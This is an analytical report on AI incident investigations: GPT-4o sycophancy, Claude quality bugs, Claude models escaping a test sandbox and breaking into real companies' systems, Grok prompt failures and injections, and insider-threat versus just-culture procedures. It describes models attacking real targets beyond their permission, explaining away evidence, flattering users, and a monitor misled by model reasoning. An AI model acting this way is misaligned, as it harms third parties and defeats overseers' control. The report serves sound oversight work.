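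OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

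This part of the account is the most useful to other developers, since any company that relies on user ratings and short trials could make the same mistake. OpenAI needed some prompting to provide it. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. However, the longer statement still doesn't include a measure of how sycophantic the model had become.

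Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough. Suppose a model normally passes 70% of a test's tasks and a bug lowers that to 67%. Testers would need about 1,900 tasks for each version to distinguish the drop from random variation (by two standard errors). A test with 200 tasks would usually miss it. A bug that affected one request in 125 would lower the score by far less than three points.

Rules meant to protect users also slowed the engineers down. Anthropic restricts its staff's access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't see many of the answers they needed. Anthropic kept this restriction, which is reasonable, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports and more sensitive tests, some of which would run continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised at the apparent lack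 of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. He thought Anthropic was relying too much on broad evaluations.

Six months later, Anthropic had a similar problem. Three changes it made to Claude Code between 4 March and 16 April 2026 made the tool worse. One was the line about short messages. Another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the model lost its record of why it was doing things. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it on many of the company's machines.

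Users found the problem both times. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. By April 2026 some users were angry, and Fortune (2026) quoted complaints that Anthropic had "gaslit" them by being slow to admit a fault. The 2026 faults were in the product around the model, so the tests promised in 2025 might not have caught them. Still, Anthropic's tests missed a second decline in quality after it had published a candid report on how they missed the first.

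### What OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

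The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that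 the target was real.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began. By 30 July it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Nobody outside was likely to report these incidents, so without OpenAI's disclosure they could have stayed hidden much longer.

Anthropic needed a description of the failure, which was that a model in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet. Sharing indicators of compromise would not have helped, because OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. A search for the same exploit would have found nothing. Anthropic asked other developers to run searches like its own. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, though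 the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

In August, while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case of similar severity.

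That result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. Anthropic found separately that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the whole environment was simulated.

### When the model's explanation is wrong

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, mainly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

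A model's written reasoning is somewhat like a witness statement, but investigators can test it in ways that air accident investigators can't test a pilot. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

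Anthropic also edited the evidence at chosen points in the transcripts and restarted the models from there. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. It gave up its planned upload only when the text explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet. Opus 4.7 responded to different information in its replays.

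| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the target was a long-established business | About 67% |
| A banner on the target saying that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Telling Opus 4.7 clearly what it was allowed to touch made a difference, but more proof that the company was real did not, because the model had already identified it as real. Operators can act on this immediately, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access").

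Comparing versions gave mixed results. In simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also thought they were in a simulation, and this time they were right.

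Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a single cause in training, but it did test one possible cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. Flawed exercises can therefore produce such behaviour, though they may not have caused these incidents.

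Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. For most tests, especially those run by outside firms, Anthropic also monitored only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterward.

A security response could have stopped once engineers closed the open connection and the victims changed their passwords. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But after only a security response, Mythos 5 would have kept its tendency to explain away evidence, and the next operator who gave it an impossible task and a live connection might have had the same trouble.

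### What outside investigators would need

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that developers log incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four developers.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning changed along the way. They would ask whether it deceived anyone, whether several copies worked together, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the training that encouraged the behaviour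 and check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses it. This search for what in training gave the model its "motives" replaces a security team's usual questions about who the attacker was and what they wanted.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents in training. For the most thorough work, METR suggests retraining without parts of the data.

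METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts. Anthropic's experience supports doing both, since it published its report within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure and got an important conclusion wrong. Computing costs would be high, particularly for retraining. Each outside body with this much access is also another target for hackers. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

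Investigators' independence is harder to arrange than their access to evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks.

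Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has since given METR researchers the same level of access to internal systems as its own employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need this kind of access because some of the worst risks arise long before a model is ready for release. However, researchers who work inside a company for months may come to depend on its goodwill. METR gets only the access the developer agrees to, which the developer can reduce next time, whereas an air accident investigator has legal powers to demand evidence.

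### What attackers and rivals learn

Reports this detailed mostly don't help attackers. Reading about a routing error doesn't enable anyone outside Anthropic to cause one, and Anthropic had fixed the bugs before it published. OpenAI's account reveals that users' ratings influence training, which might encourage somebody to rate answers in bulk, but every user could already see the rating buttons.

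The evaluation incidents needed more care. Anthropic did not name the organisations and released only the transcript of the PyPI attack, lightly redacted. The techniques were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's admission that some monitors would have missed Mythos 5 is the detail most likely to help someone with bad intentions. A company could reasonably hold that back until it had strengthened the monitors, though Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour.

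Secrecy also hurts security teams. Two victims did not know they had intruders in their systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security companies checking new software for malware, and one of them leaked its credentials during the check. Any company that runs a similar scanner can now test whether it would leak credentials too.

Rivals do gain from this kind of disclosure. According to Willison, Anthropic said it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. An OpenAI engineer publicly praised the write-up, and a competitor using the same Google chips could avoid the compiler bug without spending weeks looking for it. But Anthropic benefited in turn when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer that withholds its own findings is relying on others to disclose more than it does.

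Some details are worth protecting, such as the exact composition of a training run. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers about the removals and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public, saying it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Developers could use the same terms for incident reports, although readers would have to trust METR's account of the evidence they cannot see.

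## AI failures publicly blamed on attackers, rogue employees or users

OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their own engineering for the flattery and the poor answers. Companies have blamed other AI failures on a person, such as a hostile user or an employee who broke the rules. Such an explanation can be true and still leave out why the system allowed one person to cause so much trouble.

### A test for claims of blame

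Suppose a bank's chatbot starts insulting customers, and the bank publicly blames a hacker. Customers, journalists and regulators can ask four questions about the claim.

| Question | How to find out | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the blamed act happen? | Look for logs, hostile messages or the text of a changed instruction | The explanation may be right, though perhaps incomplete |
| Would the harm have occurred without it? | Undo the act on a test copy and see whether the insults continue | The act did not cause the harm |
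| Would an ordinary user have triggered the same behaviour? | Send plain requests to the copy | The system has a fault that someone will trigger again |
| Has the company shown evidence? | Check whether outsiders can examine any of it | Outsiders can judge the explanation for themselves |

An ordinary user here is anyone who types plain requests, without tricks or special access, whatever their motives. Suppose a bank blames a hacker for insults from its chatbot. The bank may be right about the hacker, but the chatbot is still faulty if an angry customer typing in capital letters would have set off the same insults a few days later. If the bank publishes no evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether its claim is true.

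### Tay

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, about 100 a minute and far more than staff could have checked. Many of the tweets that people noticed were offensive. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and explained what had happened. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study from Ethics Unwrapped, quotes his explanation that Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability.

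The attack very probably happened, and Tay's first day would presumably have gone better without it. The explanation does less to establish whether an ordinary user could have done the same. Lee did not describe how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then learned the phrases. If so, anyone with a Twitter account could have done it.

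Tay was designed to learn from strangers in public, so blocking one phrase would have left it open to manipulation by other groups. Microsoft called the problem a "vulnerability", which suggests a hole that engineers can patch, and planned to bring Tay back once it had done so. Lee accepted "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the attack, which some later statements about other chatbots did not do.

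### Three explanations for Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users publicly on X, his social network. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that xAI adds to each conversation. In February 2025, users found a new instruction there to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

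Babuschkin's explanation passes most of the test. Users could read the line in Grok's instructions, and it directly accounts for what Grok did. But anyone who asked a plain question about misinformation could have received the distorted answer. His account also implies that one employee could change a live product's instructions without approval, regardless of that employee's previous job.

Adding a missing check can reduce risk more than removing the person responsible. Suppose 50 employees can edit the prompt, and each has a 1% chance of making a harmful edit in a year. The chance of at least one harmful edit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. Dismissing one employee lowers it only to 38.9%, and hiring a replacement raises it again. A reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful edits would cut the chance of one getting through to about 5%.

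On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers to unrelated questions. Two days later, xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its code review.

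xAI did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin noted. That is defensible, since strangers might well have harassed a named employee. But xAI could have described the person's role, their apparent motive and the gap in the review process without giving a name. Outsiders could see that Grok's answers had changed, but they had to take the company's word for the rest.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also promised to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, The Decoder reported.

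Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's first explanation pointed towards users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so open to manipulation. But Grok had produced some of these replies without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

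xAI gave a fuller account late on 11 July. An update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back old instructions. To find the harmful ones, engineers ran ablation tests, in which they took out parts of the instructions and compared the results. They identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together these led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing.

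This was the most useful of xAI's explanations because other developers can check their own prompts for similar lines. It also shows how much the May remedies covered.

| Remedy promised in May | What it can catch | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the system prompt | A bad line in the published text, like the one users found in February | The harmful lines came in through old code, so the published text probably did not contain them |
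| Review every employee's change to the prompt | One person acting alone | xAI blamed a code update and did not call it unauthorised |
| Watch Grok's answers around the clock | Bad answers that automated systems miss | xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. |

After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt. Publishing prompts is worthwhile, since users had found the February line by reading the prompt. But readers cannot confirm that the text the company posts is everything the model receives.

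xAI had described the cause as independent of the underlying model, but on 12 July Musk wrote, in a post quoted by Maginative, that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The ablation tests cannot settle whether the model contributed, because they show only that the behaviour depended on the three lines. A different model given the same lines might have become rude without praising Hitler, but xAI did not report testing the lines on another model. It also did not explain why the old instructions were still in the code or how it had tested the update.

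A later lawsuit suggests that the problem went beyond one update, though it gives only one side's account. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI did not prioritize safety when developing Grok, according to the Ukrainian news report *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026).

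### The misuse defence in the Raine lawsuit

In the Grok cases, xAI mostly blamed its own staff or code. In its November 2025 reply to a lawsuit, OpenAI put part of the blame on a user who had died.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. In its reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

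OpenAI also argued that if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Radio Royal. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI pointed out that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Nobody disputes that the conversations took place. Whether Raine would have died without them is a question for the court, and it may have no certain answer. The misuse label is least convincing when applied to ordinary use. In August, OpenAI had told Gizmodo that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may "degrade". Long conversations are a normal way to use a chatbot, so a user who runs into this known weakness during one has not tricked the system. OpenAI had also built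 crisis referrals because it expected some users to be in distress.

OpenAI could reply that the legal question is what it could have foreseen by April, before it publicly described the weakness. But in October the family also alleged that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's safeguards months before the death, so that the chatbot tried to comfort and engage users where it had previously refused (Jungco, 2025, *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*). If that is right, a design decision was part of the cause. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

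Whether a failure is blamed on the user or the product determines who has to change. If a teenager misused a working product, the remedy is to enforce the rules against users like him, perhaps by closing their accounts. If the safeguards weakened during a long conversation, the developer has to repair the model. OpenAI's lawyers argued misuse, but its engineers worked on the model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up gradually. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It did not link the update to the lawsuit.

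A legal filing also differs from a public explanation because defendants usually list every available defence early, including ones they may never press. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that as a defendant it had to answer the allegations, and that it had given the chat transcripts to the court under seal to limit how much sensitive material it made public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

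A court can also order a company to produce evidence it would never publish. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that Raine's case is now part of the single California proceeding on ChatGPT and mental health, in which the parties can share the documents each side hands over in discovery. Internal test results from before April 2025 would help show whether the harm was foreseeable, though the parties may keep them confidential.

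### Blaming users for Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (OECD, 2026) puts the total between 29 December and 9 January at about 3 million, including 23,000 images likely to show minors.

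X's safety team responded on 3 January by warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content could lose their accounts and face legal consequences. It neither apologised for what Grok could do nor announced a fix (Ars Technica, 2026, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*). On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He added that adversarial prompts, or "hacking", sometimes produced unexpected results, and that the company fixed these immediately (Etyang, 2026, *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content*).

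The available evidence indicates that hacking was not the main cause. Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 50,000 requests to Grok and found that words such as "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common, KEYT reported. People were asking plainly, and Grok was complying. Users are responsible for their requests, and some committed serious crimes. But a product that turns plain requests into such images also lacks a safeguard, so this was a mixed-cause incident.

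xAI has put real effort into pursuing users. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. In the complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. It also wants Harwood to cover what it has to pay in lawsuits brought by his victims, under a clause in its terms of service.

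Musk had joined the bikini trend, asking Grok for such an image of himself and replying "perfect". In lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia allege that executives removed standard safeguards on purpose to win users. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports their claim that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and advises users on getting round its limits. A spokesperson for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not immediately comment. No court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, the company intended the system to work this way, so neither misuse nor malfunction describes its role.

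In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk and a call to kill him. Users had planted the statements in their own profiles, which Grok read and repeated, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). When someone asked Grok to explain, it replied that a "prompt injection" was responsible. The reply was a chatbot's output, not a statement by xAI, and a chatbot can generate a plausible cause without access to the logs. The explanation seems correct here, because the users acted deliberately and Grok would probably not have posted the statements otherwise. The incident also exposes a design flaw, because Grok treated text that strangers had written about themselves as something to repeat.

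### Why companies name a culprit early

Companies often have good reason to suspect a person. Attackers stole Cline's publishing key, employees sometimes sabotage their employers' systems, and people have committed crimes with Grok. A company that waited to finish a full inquiry before mentioning an attacker would leave other possible victims unprotected for weeks.

Companies also make early statements under pressure, before anyone knows much. xAI took about three days to get from Musk's remark about user prompts to the three lines of instructions. An early explanation can still help users. In May 2025, after Grok raised South African politics in answers about other subjects, xAI told users that a changed instruction was responsible and that the company had reversed it. Without that explanation, users would have been left to guess whether the whole model had changed.

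These are arguments for speaking early, which a company can do without being certain who was responsible. In May, xAI could have said with high confidence that someone had changed the prompt, with moderate confidence that the person acted alone, and that it did not yet know how the change got past review. It could also have set a date for a second statement. OpenAI did something similar after the sycophancy episode, when it published a first account with little detail and later a fuller one.

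### What happens when people accept the explanation

Once a company and its users accept that an attacker or a rogue employee caused a failure, they have little reason to keep looking for the latent flaw. The company removes the person or blocks the account, the behaviour stops, and the case looks solved. In May 2025, investigating only the unauthorised edit would have meant checking who could edit Grok's prompt. Also checking how else text could reach Grok's instructions might have turned up the old code two months before it did any harm, although xAI has not said when the code entered the system.

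The image case more clearly shows the drawback of blaming users. X answered the first week of complaints by threatening users, while Grok kept producing images on request. Suspending an account removed one person, but anyone else could type the same words. In June 2026, months after the company had pledged to act, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Blaming users let X respond to the scandal without mentioning its safeguards, though it does not prove that the company neglected them.

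Blaming a person also gives other developers less to learn from. If they read that a rogue employee changed a prompt, they may check who has access to their own prompts, which is useful but limited. From xAI's July account, they can learn that telling a model to match the tone of a conversation may lead it to copy hatred. Incident databases may also record a company's first explanation as the cause.

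To avoid ending an investigation too early, a company can test whether the failure recurs on a copy of the system without the act it blamed. If it does, the investigation should continue, even if the culprit has confessed. If it doesn't, the company still has to find out why nothing stopped that person's act. Colleagues of the blamed person may know why, but they are less likely to volunteer it if they expect to be blamed next.

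## Investigating staff: insider-threat procedure and just culture

How much information colleagues volunteer after an incident depends largely on how the company treats the person whose action preceded it. An AI developer can borrow either of two established approaches. Insider-threat procedure comes from security work and treats the employee as a possible opponent, so investigators collect evidence before the employee knows about the inquiry. Just culture comes from aviation and medicine, and its investigators talk to the employee early and ask why the action seemed sensible at the time.

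Suppose an engineer increases the weight of users' thumbs-up ratings in a model's training and skips the review that company rules require. The company releases the model, and it assures users that they know better than their doctors. Investigators can tell from the logs who changed the setting and when, but not why.

### Investigating without telling the person

CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists new material on remote work, AI and "adverse employee separations", meaning departures that go badly. The guide's definition of an insider threat covers negligence and unintentional actions as well as malice, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), so the same programme can handle both an engineer's typing mistake and deliberate spying.

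The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers how US government agencies appoint a senior official, monitor what people do on their networks, and combine the results for analysis and response.

Nexus SecOps' *Insider Threat Playbook*, a template for security teams, gives a typical order of steps for an investigation. At first, only the head of incident response hears about the alert, and that person opens a confidential record and saves the logs. If data is leaving the company or somebody is in danger, the team gets emergency legal advice and may block transfers or slow the employee's connection without alerting them. Otherwise, the team meets confidentially with lawyers and human resources, decides how far to investigate, and covertly searches files, logs and email. If there is enough evidence, the company goes to the police or handles the matter itself.

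Secrecy makes sense against a thief, who could finish copying or delete the traces if warned, but it is harder on an innocent person. When the evidence is insufficient, the template's next step is to keep monitoring, with weekly meetings between responders and lawyers. The engineer could be monitored for weeks before anybody asked her about the setting.

### Separating error, risky habit, recklessness and sabotage

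In 1997 the psychologist James Reason described a just culture as one where people trust that they can report safety problems and also know which behaviour is unacceptable. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he criticised the older "no-blame" culture because it failed to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things, and because it offered no proper way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He wrote that aviation organisations that had tried to make this distinction judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. The figure is rough and comes from organisations judging their own staff, but if it held at an AI developer, starting every case with covert surveillance would mean secretly watching about nine blameless people for each culpable one.

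Marx's *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), a primer for hospital executives, describes four kinds of conduct, which can overlap. Human error is inadvertently doing something other than what one should have done. Negligence is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk. The fourth kind is knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not doing so is dangerous. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* uses a newer division into three, in which at-risk behaviour is roughly a risky shortcut that has become a habit and no longer feels dangerous. The engineer's log entry would look much the same in all of the following cases.

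| What the engineer did | Kind of conduct | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 in a form that sent the change straight to training | Human error | Make the form question unusual values |
| Skipped the review because her team always does for small changes | Risky habit, and a knowing breach of the rule | Coach the team and find out why people avoid the review |
| Saw a test warn of harmful answers, then forged a reviewer's approval to meet a deadline | Recklessness | Discipline her |
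| Wanted to ruin a colleague's model | Sabotage | Use insider-threat procedure, and perhaps call the police |

Marx's cases show why a company shouldn't judge staff by the amount of harm they cause. In one, a hospital worker who draws blood breaks the rules by taking her tubes away to label them, because the patient wants the bright lights off. She picks up another patient's tube by mistake, and her patient has a fairly severe reaction to the wrong blood. In another, a technologist forges a colleague's initials on a required second check because she dislikes the supervisor she would have to ask. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Marx considers the second woman reckless but not the first, because the first saw no serious risk in what she was doing.

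He contrasts this with a points system that a Texas hospital used until shortly before he wrote. A medication error earned 5 points if it did no harm and 70 if the patient died, and more than 55 points could get a nurse fired. Marx estimated that a drunk nurse who got lucky might have collected 10 to 20 points, which meant coaching or a written warning.

Reason turned these distinctions into a series of questions, which investigators put separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident.

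1. Did the person intend both the action and its result? If so, the case may be sabotage, and the police or courts will probably deal with it.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure? If so, was that procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? A bad procedure shifts much of the responsibility to the organisation.
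4. Could someone else with the same motivation, competence and qualifications have made the same error in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless. If it is no, investigators look for gaps in training, selection or experience before they consider negligence.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history may call for more training or counselling, and doesn't by itself prove fault.

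In the substitution test, investigators ask the person's peers whether they would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. Peers who know that the model gave dangerous advice will find it easy to say they would have been more careful. When the person skipped a review, an engineer who answers "I'd have done the same" is admitting that she skips reviews too, so the test works only if peers don't expect to be punished for an honest answer.

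Software companies run a related review after an outage, often called a "blameless postmortem". The people involved write down what they saw and did, in order, and the company promises not to punish them for it. The review produces a list of repairs, such as an automatic check on unusual settings. It leaves out Reason's questions about culpability, which makes it quicker but less complete. In *How to set up a reporting system*, Laursen (2026) credits the safety researcher Sidney Dekker with a similar contrast between punishment, which treats the culprit as a unique part of the failure, and learning, which treats failure as part of the system. Laursen concludes in the slides, "You can learn or you can blame". Reason and Marx think an organisation has to do some of both.

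### The same engineer under each procedure

In the second row of the table, the engineer skipped a review that her whole team skips. Under insider-threat procedure, the security team saves the logs on the first day and tells only a lawyer and someone in human resources. It spends two weeks on her messages and downloads and finds no contact with rivals and no other unexplained changes. When the company then calls her in, she sees that a lawyer is present, gets one of her own and says as little as possible. By now the company knows that she probably acted alone and without malice.

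Under just culture, an investigator talks to the employee on the first day. She explains that a review takes nine working days, that the release was four days away, and that her team treats changes to reward weights as routine tuning. She also mentions two similar changes that colleagues made for the same release, which the company can check that afternoon. A search of her messages would not be designed to find this information. When xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's behaviour in May 2025, its public account included nothing of this kind.

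If she were a saboteur, however, the first-day conversation would have warned her, and the story about the slow review would have made a good cover. Copying the logs before speaking to her removes much of that danger, takes little time and doesn't involve accusing anyone.

A rule that any deliberate breach leads to discipline would also make staff less candid. Marx warns that they will say they followed the procedure. He cites an American airline that found a knowing violation of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, so under such a rule, investigators would lose explanations in most of its cases. Most of those violations had become normal practice, and the mechanics didn't know how much risk they added.

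### Does protection make people report more?

Denmark provides the best-known evidence. In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001 to make reporting confidential and to protect people who reported. In the first year, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network.

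Protection alone probably doesn't explain the 65-fold rise in reports. The new law also made it an offence for a controller not to report, and the air traffic service set up a department of six investigators, briefed staff widely and sent feedback to everyone who reported. Many of the new reports concerned kinds of event that nobody had reported before. Reports of losses of separation, where aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Figures for August 2001 to July 2003, in a conference paper on ICAO's site, show reports about flights rising by more than 75%. These smaller increases are a better guide to what an AI developer might expect. The fall after 1997 also supports this, and it isn't complicated by a new duty to report.

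The Danish protection requires controllers to report within 72 hours and doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. A similar rule at an AI developer would protect the engineer if she reported the skipped review before the release. It might not protect her once the model had harmed someone, so staff would have a reason to report early.

### What a blameless review can hide

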